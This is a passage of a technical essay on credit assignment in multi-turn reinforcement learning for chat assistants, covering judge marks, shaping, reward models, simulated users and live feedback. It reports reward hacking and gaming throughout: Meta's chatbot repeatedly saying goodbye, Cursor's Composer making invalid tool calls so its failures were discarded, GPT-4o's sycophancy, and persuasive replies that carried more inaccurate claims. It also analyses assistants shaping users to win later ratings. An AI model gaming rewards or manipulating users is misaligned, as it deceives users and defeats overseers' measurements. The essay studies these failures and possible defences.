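Suppose a judge marks every message in the two-choice example as a pass or a fail. In turn 1, A passes 60% of the time and B 40%, a difference of $\Delta = 0.2$. In later turns, both pass half the time. There is no final rating, and a baseline of $\tfrac12$ removes the average mark. With own-turn credit, the noise scale is $T/\Delta^2 - 1$, or about 250 conversations at ten turns. If the marks flow back, the first message's credit also includes nine marks that it did not affect, and the noise scale rises to

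$$\frac{T(T+1)}{2\Delta^2} - 1,$$

or about 1,400 conversations.

Both figures are far below the 25,000 conversations that REINFORCE needs when users' ratings differ by $\delta = 0.02$, because the judge's scores for A and B differ by ten times as much. The limit of $1/\delta^2$ no longer applies, but only because training now uses the judge's scores instead of users' ratings. If the judge prefers B, the assistant learns to send B, even if users would have rated A higher.

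*SocialRL* adds marks of this kind to a final reward. A language model plays a character with a private goal and talks to another model for 10 to 20 turns. After each message from the first model, a judge model writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each of six dimensions. Two dimensions concern the goal (advancing it and positioning for it), two concern the relationship (attunement to the other person and staying in character), and two concern coherence and the general quality of the turn. The mark is a weighted average of the pass rates, with more weight on rapport early in the dialogue and on the goal in the middle. The reward for each turn is 0.3 times its mark, and the last turn also receives the full final reward.

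The researchers trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them against four conversation partners on four benchmarks. Goal achievement rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points over the untrained models. On the main benchmark, which has 259 test scenarios, the gains ranged from 3.9 points for Qwen3-8B to 21.8 for Gemma-3-4B, which started out weakest.

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time, using Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5.5 as its partner:

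| Version | Goals achieved (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.5 |
| PPO, final reward only | 53.2 |
| GRPO, all rewards | 53.4 |
| PPO, without marks for advancing the goal | 55.3 |
| PPO, equal weights on all six dimensions | 58.7 |
| PPO, without marks for attunement | 61.8 |
| PPO, all rewards | 63.3 |

The assistant learned the behavior that the judge rewarded. Dropping the judge's marks for attunement barely affected the goals but reduced the improvement in the relationship from 0.516 to 0.401, on a scale from −1 to 1.

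Training on the final reward alone barely improved the model in 100 iterations of 1,060 dialogues each. Noise is one possible reason. Another is that $\lambda$ and the discount factor, which shrinks rewards for each turn of delay, were both 0.95, so in a 15-turn dialogue the final error reaches the first message directly with a weight of only 0.24. With the same marks as PPO, GRPO gained less than a point, so marks don't help much by themselves. This fits the paper's argument that a baseline has to follow the state of the dialogue. Only testing was repeated, not training, so a lucky or unlucky training run could account for part of any of these differences.

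The researchers compared the judge's marks with those of human annotators on 497 turns and found a correlation of 0.816. This shows that people agree with the marks, but not that well-marked turns cause better outcomes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* treats any judge's mark as a proxy for a turn's contribution until someone has checked it against how the outcome changes when the turn is changed.

Adding up marks can also reward stalling. A *SocialRL* dialogue may end early once the character achieves its goal. Delaying a guaranteed success by one turn reduces the return by 0.05 through discounting but adds one more mark, worth up to 0.285. Stalling therefore increases the return whenever that mark is above about 18% of its maximum, unless the judge marks stalling down.

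More frequent rewards don't help every training method equally. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied the frequency in TextWorld, a text adventure game that can reward intermediate steps. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters for 3,000 episodes, starting from a success rate of 29%. The success rates after training, in per cent, were:

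| Average steps per reward | PPO | Leave-one-out REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (end of task only) | 41 | 35 |
| 2.89 | 29 | 55 |
| 1.17 | 58 | 55 |

Leave-one-out REINFORCE gained 20 points from the first increase in reward frequency and nothing from the second. PPO got worse at the middle frequency, where it learned nothing, then improved at the highest. The table gives only one number per setting, so an unstable run may explain PPO's drop.

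The source of the reward made a larger difference when Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a model to fix software. The model solved 22% of the tasks when rewarded for the share of real unit tests its code passed, 9.3% when GPT-4.1 wrote the tests, 7.2% when a smaller specialised model wrote them, and 4% without training. These rewards came at the end of the task, but a judge that scores each turn can be just as wrong as the model-written tests, and conversations have no unit tests to use instead.

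### Turn rewards computed from the final outcome

A developer who doesn't trust a judge can divide the final reward among the turns instead. Dividing it evenly changes nothing important. Each message gets $R/T$ instead of $R$, so signal and noise shrink together and the noise scale stays the same. Giving all the credit to one turn does change the noise scale. With ten turns and $\delta = 0.02$, the two-choice example needs the following numbers of conversations:

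| Where the credit goes | Only the first choice matters | Every choice matters equally |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly to all turns | 25,000 | 250 |
| To one turn at random | 250,000 | 2,500 |
| To the first turn | 2,500 | 2,500 |

If only one turn in a ten-turn conversation matters, giving that turn all the credit takes a tenth as much data as splitting the credit evenly, while giving it to a random turn takes ten times as much. With $T$ turns, picking one beats an even split only if the pick is right more than $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the time, which is about 32% for ten turns. If all ten turns matter, giving any one of them all the credit takes ten times as much data as an even split.

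Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, found the second pattern in customer-service agents. Their agents look up and change orders in a shop's database, and a program checks the database at the end. For each of five random seeds, the researchers collected one batch of attempts from a model with 14 billion parameters. From that batch they trained several versions of the model, each with a single update, that differed only in how the reward was scored and spread.

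They used a graded final score based on how close the database was to the right state. Spreading the resulting advantage evenly across turns raised the average result on held-out tasks from 0.522 to 0.563. Concentrating it on the turns where the database moved closer to the right state lowered the result to 0.510. Concentrating it on random turns instead gave 0.513 on the four seeds that included this test, about the same as targeting progress. With an all-or-nothing final score, spreading the advantage evenly gave 0.484, which is worse than no training.

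Zhou and colleagues attribute this to coverage. In 98% of attempts, all the measurable progress came in the one turn when the agent wrote its changes to the database. But success required a chain of five to eight tool calls, because an agent must look up an order before exchanging it. Since the credit was concentrated on the database write, training reinforced that turn and not the other calls in the chain.

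A second test used a model from a different family and 20 seeds, and held the total credit constant. The success rate was 4.8 percentage points lower when the credit went to a single turn than when it was spread over all turns. Widening the credit to the steps that the checking program could verify recovered 3.1 points, and including every tool call recovered another 2.7, which closed the gap. In an artificial task, targeting credit worked better than spreading it only when the program could verify about four-fifths of the necessary steps.

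These results come from single updates, so they don't show what happens over a full training run. They also test only a crude way of choosing turns, based on database changes. A judge or critic that identifies an early lookup as important adds information that database changes don't provide. The results still set a standard for such methods, which should beat both splitting the reward evenly across turns and concentrating it to the same degree on random turns.

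Concentrated credit, like a learned critic, favours user-shaping that produces a visible reaction. If the developer credited only the turns after which the user sounds happier, the flattery in turn 10 would get the credit and the remark about relatives might get none. Splitting the credit evenly would still reinforce the remark, but the gradient would be as noisy as in plain REINFORCE.

### Potential-based shaping

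*SocialRL*'s incentive to stall arises because marks accumulate. Potential-based shaping, which dates from 1999, avoids this by paying for changes in a score instead of for the score itself. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PGPO*, give the general form. The developer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a number for each state of the conversation, and adds to turn $t$ the reward

$$F_t = \Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t),$$

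here without discounting. Over a whole conversation, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} F_t = \Phi(h_{T+1}) - \Phi(h_1).$$

If the developer sets the potential to zero once the conversation ends, only $-\Phi(h_1)$ remains. The opening message determines this term before the assistant acts, so the added rewards change every policy's expected total by the same amount, and whichever policy was best before is still best.

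Suppose an assistant alarms the woman about her draft and then comforts her. A judge who scores each message on its merits may give the comfort a high reward, and will do so again each time the assistant repeats the cycle. Suppose instead that each message is rewarded by the change in $\Phi$, a measure of her mood. If $\Phi$ falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and then returns to 0.6, the assistant loses 0.3 for the alarm and gains 0.3 for the comfort, so it gets no net reward from the cycle.

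The effect on variance follows from the same sum. If all rewards flow back, message $t$ gets credit for

$$R + \sum_{k=t}^{T} F_k = R - \Phi(h_t).$$

The potential has become a baseline, so it can reduce the noise only as much as a baseline can. If the potential equals the expected reward $V_t$, this is the same as using a critic as a baseline. With own-turn credit, each message instead gets $F_t$, and the last message also gets $R$. With the same potential, these credits are the critic's temporal-difference errors, so they give the same large reduction in noise and depend just as much on an accurate prediction. Potential-based shaping therefore adds no new way to reduce noise, but it lets the developer supply the prediction by hand or from another model.

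The guarantee requires a fixed potential with a constant value at the end. Zheng and colleagues' method meets neither condition, and they note that it lacks the classical guarantee. It sets the potential of a state to the average return of all the attempts that passed through that state, recalculates the potentials for every batch, and uses the normalised differences as advantages. A useful action in a failed attempt can then still get credit if it led to a state from which other attempts succeeded. Like other methods that group identical states, this one is hard to apply to real conversations.

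Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, build a potential from the known answer to a question. Their agents search through documents over many turns. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model calculates the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens given the transcript so far. Let $d_k$ be the distance of this number from zero after $k$ calls, plus a small constant. The reward for the next call is

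$$\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

A search that halves the distance earns a reward of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, however far the agent was from the answer. A search that adds nothing earns zero. The sum over the task depends only on the first and last distances, so the agent can't increase it by running useless searches. The researchers also average each reward with those of the next few calls, because a search may not help until the agent opens a result. After this averaging, the sum no longer telescopes exactly. They then add GRPO's usual advantage for a correct final answer.

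On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research over a fixed set of documents, the score rose from 7.2 to 35.6 for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 8.4 to 42.6 for one with 30 billion. These gains are over the untrained models, so they include any gain the final reward would have produced alone. The method also needs a correct answer, which a request for help with a letter doesn't have. The closest substitute would be a critic that predicts the probability of a thumbs-up.

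*MICA* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) applies potential differences to emotional support. A judge model tracks a simulated user's needs to be understood, comforted and helped forward. The distance $\phi$ from the point where all three needs are satisfied measures how much support the user still needs, and each turn's reward is the reduction in $\phi$. *MICA* has no separate final reward and doesn't hold the last potential constant, so the undiscounted total is the overall improvement in the user's state. This makes the potential differences the objective itself rather than an addition that leaves an existing objective unchanged.

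Because the total telescopes, a method that uses only the total is training on a terminal reward. The experiment therefore compares a reward per turn with a reward at the end while using the same judge, the same information and the same number of conversations. GRPO and one version of REINFORCE++, another method without a critic, received only the total. A second version gave each message its own turn's reward. MICA gives half the weight to that immediate reward and half to the discounted sum of rewards from that turn on, compared with other conversations at the same turn number. The average scores over three seeds on EMPA, a benchmark of long support conversations, were:

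| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.7 | 13.3 | 53.5 | 68.9 |
| GRPO, total only | 28.2 | 33.7 | 56.8 | 73.6 |
| REINFORCE++, total only | 31.7 | 33.6 | 57.2 | 74.2 |
| REINFORCE++, own turn only | 50.3 | 36.9 | 62.8 | 78.3 |
| MICA | 58.2 | 41.5 | 68.4 | 84.2 |

Rewarding each message for its own turn beat the terminal reward on all four models, by 3 to 19 points. MICA added another 5 to 8 points, though some of that gain may come from its different normalisation rather than from delayed effects. This is good evidence that the noise in a terminal reward slows learning even when the reward is accurate.

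Zhang and colleagues trained with three different judge models, and the choice of judge changed each trained model's average EMPA score only slightly, by at most 2.7 points. But all three judges could share a preference for soothing language, and the training environment comes from the same benchmark as the test. On EQ-Bench, a separate test of emotional understanding, the Qwen2.5-7B model gained only 1.3 points.

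MICA also deliberately trains the assistant to shape users, since its reward is the change in a user's state of mind. Emotional support is meant to produce such a change. But if the judge can't tell the difference, the assistant can earn reward either by helping the user with a problem or by talking them out of worrying about it.

### Whether feedback on every turn needs less data

If process rewards work better, the reason could be that terminal rewards contain too little information, or that current methods waste it. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) distinguishes outcome supervision, where the learner sees each full attempt and its result, from process supervision, where it also sees whether each step was valid. With results alone, the learner can judge a step only by the difference in results between attempts that got it right and attempts that got it wrong. In the two-choice example that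 difference is $\delta$, which is where the $1/\delta^2$ comes from. A reliable label for the first choice would identify the better choice in a few conversations, because the label wouldn't depend on the user's rating.

Rewards that only divide up the outcome help less than such labels would. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that if the data cover the relevant situations well enough, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the length of the task.

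The worry behind this debate is that a learner might need data on whole sequences of actions. If an assistant makes ten choices, each between two equally likely options, any particular sequence occurs in only one conversation in 1,024, although each single choice occurs in half of them. A method that needs data on complete sequences therefore requires exponentially more of it as tasks get longer. Under its assumptions, the theorem rules out an exponential gap, but not a factor of $T$ or $T^2$, which at fifty turns would be 50 or 2,500. All the linear growth in the earlier sections is therefore consistent with the theorem.

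Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. That fits MICA's results, where the models learned less from a telescoping total than from the turn rewards, although both contained the same judgements. It fits *SocialRL* less well, because the judge there adds information about social behaviour that the final outcomes may not contain.

They also prove that, if the developer can check answers or run continuations, the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward. The telescoping sum shows why the objective survives. Let $\mu$ be a fixed policy, such as last month's assistant. For a new policy $\pi$, the advantages measured under $\mu$ add up to

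$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^\mu(h_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \mathbb{E}\big[V^\mu(h_1)\big].$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the policy that maximizes total advantage also maximizes the expected rating. Computing the rewards still requires estimating $A^\mu$ from continuations or past ratings.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learners that collect their own data as they improve. Most earlier theory for feedback at the end of an attempt assumed a small table of states or a linear structure, but this paper allows general function approximation, which is closer to a neural network. Its bound on the amount of data needed depends on a coverability coefficient, which measures how hard it is for a single dataset to cover the situations that every possible policy would reach. The coefficient could be very large for open-ended conversation,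 because different policies may lead the same user into very different conversations.

Coverage matters for elaborate manipulation. Suppose a scheme raises the rating only if the assistant makes ten two-way choices correctly. An assistant that chooses at random completes the scheme in one conversation in 1,024, and reaches the last choice without a mistake in only one in 512. It would hardly ever discover the scheme from final ratings. If a judge rewarded each correct step, the assistant would learn the scheme one message at a time.

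### When user-shaping stays rewarded

If the final rating stays in the sum and is credited to earlier turns, the assistant is still rewarded for shaping the user, but turn marks can outweigh that reward. With *SocialRL*'s weights and no discounting, a remark that raises the final reward by 0.02 reduces the total reward if it lowers its own mark by more than about 0.07. A judge who recognises the remark about relatives as manipulative could easily deduct that much, but one who sees it as confident advice might raise the mark, which would reward the assistant twice for the same remark.

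*SocialRL* rewards influence over another person. In one test dialogue, a character has to get a slow board-game player to speed up without offending him. The untrained model tells him to take his time. The trained model proposes a timer and accepts his suggestion of ninety seconds, and he follows that rule in later turns. Most people would welcome that kind of influence, but the rewards would also favour unwelcome influence if it advanced the goal and the judge saw nothing wrong with it.

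Turn rewards that a developer computes from the final rating preserve the full incentive to earn a high rating and, when accurate, make it easier to learn how to earn one. Potential-based shaping also preserves this incentive by design. It guarantees that the best policy stays the same, whether or not that policy manipulates users.

Judging each turn separately, with own-turn credit and no final rating, removes the multi-turn incentive. The remark in turn 2 is credited only with the judge's score for turn 2. If it makes the woman easier to please in turn 10, only the message in turn 10 gets credit for that. Unlike the protection that noise gives, this protection doesn't weaken as the developer collects more conversations. The assistant may still shape users as a side effect of habits that earn immediate reward, but training doesn't select those habits for their later effects.

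The obvious cost is that useful planning loses its reward too. A clarifying question, for example, gets no credit for the better answer that follows. *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, addresses this by adding an overseer's forecast to the immediate reward. In turn $t$, training maximises

$$r^I_t + r^A_t,$$

where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. An overseer who understands why the question helps can approve it straight away, without waiting to see the result.

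An assistant trained this way has no reason to learn a strategy that the overseer can't follow, even a good one, because such a strategy earns no extra approval and probably takes some effort to carry out. The loss in performance therefore depends on how often the overseer fails to see the value of a useful step. The loss may be small for clarifying questions. It could be larger for a tutor who lets a pupil struggle with a problem so that she remembers the method.

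*MONA* presents the method as a way to reduce reward hacking over several steps in exchange for reward hacking within a single step, which should be easier to deal with. An assistant can still flatter the judge of a single turn. If the woman marks each message herself, praise for her draft is rewarded immediately in every turn. If a model marks the messages, the assistant may learn phrases that satisfy the model's criteria. What gets rewarded also depends on what the judge sees. *SocialRL*'s judge reads a message before the other person has answered. MICA's judge scores the effect on the user, so a remark that quickly makes someone feel supported is rewarded in the same turn, whatever it leads to later.

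The overseer's forecast must also come from a source other than the final ratings. If a developer trains an approval model to predict the rating from the transcript and the latest message, and the model learns that discouraging outside advice goes with higher ratings, it will approve the remark about relatives in turn 2. The optimisation still has a one-turn horizon, but the approval now includes the remark's effect on turn 10, so training again rewards shaping the user over multiple turns.

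## Reward models and simulated users: replacing the live rating

Most developers who train on feedback collect ratings from many users and fit a reward model to them, rather than feeding each live rating straight into the policy gradient. The reward model is usually a copy of a language model that reads a text and predicts its rating. The developers then train the assistant on these predictions, so nobody has to rate the new conversations.

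A reward model also removes noise from the rating. It always gives the same transcript the same score, whereas two users, or one user on different days, might rate it differently.

### Training on the predicted rating

Let $M$ be the average rating that users would give a finished conversation with transcript $h_{T+1}$. An exact reward model outputs $M$. Replacing $R$ with $M$ doesn't change the mean gradient, because the summed score $S$ is a fixed number once the transcript is known:

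$$\mathbb{E}[R\,S] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[R \mid h_{T+1}]\,S\big] = \mathbb{E}[M\,S].$$

The variance of the rating splits into a part that the transcript explains and a part that it doesn't:

$$\text{Var}(R) = \text{Var}(M) + \mathbb{E}\big[(R-M)^2\big].$$

Training on $M$ removes the second part, which is nearly all of the variance in the two-choice example. With $\delta = 0.02$, the first part is 0.0001 and the second is 0.2499.

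In that example, $M - \tfrac12$ is $+\tfrac{\delta}{2}$ if the conversation opened with A and $-\tfrac{\delta}{2}$ if it opened with B, which is the same as $\delta s_1$. The estimate from one conversation is therefore

$$\hat g = \delta s_1 \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t = \frac{\delta}{4} + \delta s_1 \sum_{t=2}^{T} s_t.$$

The first term is the true gradient, and it is the same in every conversation. The second has a variance of $\delta^2(T-1)/16$, so the noise scale falls from about $T/\delta^2$ to $T - 1$:

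| Turns | Live ratings | Exact reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 10 | 25,000 | 9 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 49 |

The remaining noise comes from the assistant's choices in later turns. The formula no longer includes the size of the effect, so with an exact reward model, a weak influence is as easy to learn as a strong one.

The drop is less extreme when other messages also affect the rating. Suppose each of the other nine choices has its own parameter and changes the chance of a thumbs-up by ten percentage points. Those changes are noise for the first choice, so its noise scale is $9 \times 0.1^2/0.02^2 = 225$ conversations, compared with about 2,500 with live ratings.

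### The ratings needed to fit the model

The reward model has to learn the effect from real ratings. As with the critic, it takes about $1/\delta^2$, or 2,500, conversations, half opening with A and half with B, to bring the standard error of the fitted effect down to the size of the effect.

If only a tenth of the conversations open with A, the number rises to about 6,900. When the choices share a parameter, fitting a separate effect for every choice brings back the factor of $T$.

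The developer collects ratings to train the reward model once, while REINFORCE with live ratings needs new ones after every change to the policy. Suppose training makes 100 updates with 100 conversations each. With an exact reward model, the signal in every update is about three times the noise. With live ratings, even all 10,000 conversations combined would be well below the noise scale of 25,000.

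However, errors in the reward model don't average out. A reward model that wrongly favours B does so in every batch, whereas a batch of live ratings that favours B by chance will probably be followed by one that doesn't. The noise scale doesn't depend on the size or sign of the fitted effect, so it is still 9 when the reward model is wrong, and a low-noise gradient isn't evidence that the model is right.

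The ratings also go out of date as the assistant changes. A model fitted to conversations with A and B has no ratings for a new message, such as a claim that the assistant has compared the woman's letter with thousands of others, so its predictions are based only on similar messages. Training favours messages that the model overrates, so the predicted rating can keep rising after the real one has stopped. The developer then has to collect new ratings, and detecting a new effect of size $\delta$ again takes about $1/\delta^2$ of them.

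### Love reactions at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a reward model to feedback from users of Meta's chatbot. Users can press and hold a message to leave a heart, called a Love reaction, so the feedback applies to individual messages.

Only about 0.1% of messages receive a live rating, so the signal is very noisy. A developer comparing two versions of the chatbot would need about 58,000 messages to bring the standard error of the difference down to the size of a 28% rise in that rate, and about 445,000 for a 9.7% rise.

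The researchers trained the reward model on a million messages, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. They included extra messages that had received hearts, to make these a tenth of the data. About 85% of the time, the model scored a message with a heart higher than one without.

Such data differ from the usual comparisons, in which a rater chooses between two replies to the same prompt. Han and colleagues note that feedback given at the end of a conversation is hard for the model to attribute to the last reply, an earlier one or something the user wrote. They tested part of this problem by randomly discarding one reply from each pair in a public dataset and labelling the rest good or bad. A reward model trained on these examples was only about 3% less accurate at ranking replies than one trained on the pairs. The test covered only the final reply, so it doesn't show that a model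 can assign credit to a remark made eight turns earlier.

To train the assistant, a model with 70 billion parameters, the researchers sampled four replies to each prompt and used the best-scoring one for the update. Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety. The researchers then randomly assigned users to one of three versions, with at least a million prompts per version:

| Weight on Love | Change in Love rate | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
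|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain. Its p-value of 0.034 was calculated as if every prompt were independent, but the researchers assigned users rather than individual prompts, and one person's reactions are probably correlated.

The farewells are a case of reward hacking, in which training raises the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Users often leave a heart as they close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Part of the measured gain could be an artefact of shorter conversations. The Love rate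 is per message, so if users leave one heart at the end, shorter conversations raise the rate without adding any hearts.

Training taught this assistant to influence its users' reactions, mostly through a more cheerful tone. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But each reply was rewarded only for the reaction it was predicted to get, with the earlier conversation held fixed. The assistant therefore got no credit for shaping users over several turns, even though the reward model took several turns as input.

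### A reward model for political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a terminal-reward setting. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with a language model that tried to change their opinion on a political issue. The conversations could last from two to ten turns and averaged seven. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, so each conversation had one outcome.

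The researchers fitted a reward model to 56,283 of these conversations. It predicted the final persuasive outcome from the conversation so far, so it is a critic as defined earlier. At each turn, a language model generated 12 or 20 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. The language model's parameters didn't change, so the procedure selected replies for their predicted persuasiveness without training the policy to produce them.

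This selection increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points in Llama models that the researchers had trained only for general conversation. The smaller model's persuasive effect, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or exceeded that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For models that companies had already trained heavily, the average gain was only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models give more consistent replies, so the candidates differ less when the reward model ranks them.

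They also tried fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This resembles REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for the chosen conversations and 0 for the rest, because it makes every message in a successful conversation more likely. The fine-tuning raised persuasion by 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. The difference between this result and the reward model's is consistent with the idea that a reward model makes better use of outcomes measured once per conversation. But the comparison isn't a clean test, because the reward model had about six times as many conversations and could compare many replies at every turn.

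The selected replies contained more factual claims, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points, even though nobody had rewarded inaccuracy. Across the experiments, persuasion increased with the number of claims. After accounting for that number, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that false claims persuaded better. When they told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

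In a follow-up to the first experiment, which didn't use the reward model, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. An outcome measured per conversation can therefore reflect a real change in the person, and about 56,000 conversations were enough to fit a model that found replies that persuaded people more. But these participants had agreed to discuss a set topic and reported their opinion directly, whereas a thumbs-up after help with a letter is much weaker evidence of what the user now believes.

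### Simulated users and replay

A developer can replace the user as well as the rating. A simulated user is usually a language model told to play a person with a given personality, goal and mood. It can hold millions of conversations, and the developer can save its state and restart it from any turn, which group baselines and mid-conversation continuations require.

Replay can even beat the limit of $1/\delta^2$, which comes from the unpredictability of live users. Suppose the simulator decides on a thumbs-up by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and checking whether it is below the user's current probability. The developer runs one conversation that opens with A and another that opens with B, using the same draw for both. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the ratings differ only when the draw falls between them, in 2% of pairs. The difference has a mean of $\delta$ and a variance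 of $\delta(1-\delta)$, so the standard error equals the effect after

$$\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} = 49 \text{ pairs},$$

or 98 conversations, compared with 2,500 for live users. The saving is smaller if the two conversations drift apart for other reasons, since the same draw may then have different consequences. If the simulator reports its probability directly, the developer doesn't need the draw at all, and the simulator serves as an exact reward model for its own invented users.

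But training with simulated users can teach the assistant to exploit only the susceptibilities those users have. If they never give up on a second opinion, the remark about relatives won't raise their ratings, however many conversations the developer runs. If they give up too easily, and the remark changes their rating by 0.2 when it would change a real user's by 0.02, the assistant can learn to use it from a hundredth as many conversations. It may then use the remark on real people, whether or not it works on them. Williams and colleagues deliberately built such a susceptibility into their simulator by making harmful choices turn out well.

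A developer could instead fit the simulator to real conversations, but detecting an effect of 0.02 would again take about 2,500 of them. The language model behind the simulator may also reproduce the effect from what people have written about advice, trust and families. The assistant could then learn a way of influencing people before it has talked to any real users.

### Live feedback at Cursor

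Cursor, which makes a code editor, avoids simulated users in part of its training. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that models of users always introduce some error.

The company first used live feedback for Tab, a model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a policy gradient computed directly from what users accept and reject, with no separate reward model. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion gets 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. Showing a suggestion therefore has a higher expected reward than showing none only if the user's chance of accepting it is above 25%.

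Cursor's Tab model gets feedback on each suggestion, so no long conversation adds noise. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor needs at least an hour and a half to release a version and collect data for the next update, and Tab handles about 25 million requests in that time. If one request in a hundred offered a balanced choice between two kinds of suggestion, an effect of 0.2 percentage points would be as large as the standard error. With that much data, noise does little to stop the model from learning a habit that raises its reward immediately.

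The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1%. The model had mostly learned to leave out suggestions that users would reject, which does little to shape users' behavior.

In 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out programming tasks in conversation. Users' responses provide the rewards, and the company can release a new version about every five hours. Jackson and colleagues say that the objective is noisy even with fresh data and that progress requires large batches. In A/B tests, which randomly give users different versions, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

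Most of this feedback concerns a single edit and arrives within an hour, so it is closer to a rating per message than per conversation. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as the model comes to work alone for hours and the user judges only the complete result.

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer began to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted. Cursor fixed this by treating the discarded examples as negative ones. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

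The second habit changed what users could judge, because they couldn't reject edits the model never made. Cursor found this habit by monitoring how often the model edited code. In both habits, the model exploited how the reward was calculated, without needing to change what users believed or wanted.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because people who are trying to get something done notice when it fails. This is plausible for code that breaks, but less so for influence that the user doesn't notice. The woman with the job application never sees how her brother would have corrected the letter, so she doesn't know to complain.

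### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update was sycophantic, in that it flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including memory and fresher data, had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) put more of the blame on feedback, reporting in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to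 exchanges that users had liked.

OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as feedback on individual responses. Training also rated the model's individual responses to a prompt and made the higher-rated ones more likely. No user had seen these new responses, so the thumbs-based reward was presumably a model's prediction. Earlier updates also relied on feedback about single answers. Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model* reports that researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained GPT-4o on their choices.

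So rewards for individual messages probably taught GPT-4o flattery like the praise in the tenth message to the woman with the letter. The case shows that feedback from a very large number of users can teach an assistant to please them in ways that harm some of them, but it isn't evidence that a reward at the end of a conversation taught the model to prepare users for a later rating.

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period could penalise flattery that users tire of, but it could also reward lasting influence, such as a habit of consulting the assistant before anyone else.

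### Choosing between versions by retention

Users' reactions shaped the update through testing as well as training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many versions, kept a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and then ran A/B tests on those. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

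A test like this can favour user-shaping even if no message received credit for it. Suppose one version happens to discourage outside advice slightly more often than another, and its users therefore return more often. Because the test compares the return rates of the two groups, it selects that version, along with the behaviour that raised its return rate, without identifying the remark, turn or conversation responsible.

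Conversation length doesn't add noise the way it does for REINFORCE, because the test doesn't sum scores over turns. If half the users return the next day and each version has a million users, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07 percentage points. The test also captures effects that build up over several conversations, which a rating at the end of one conversation can miss.

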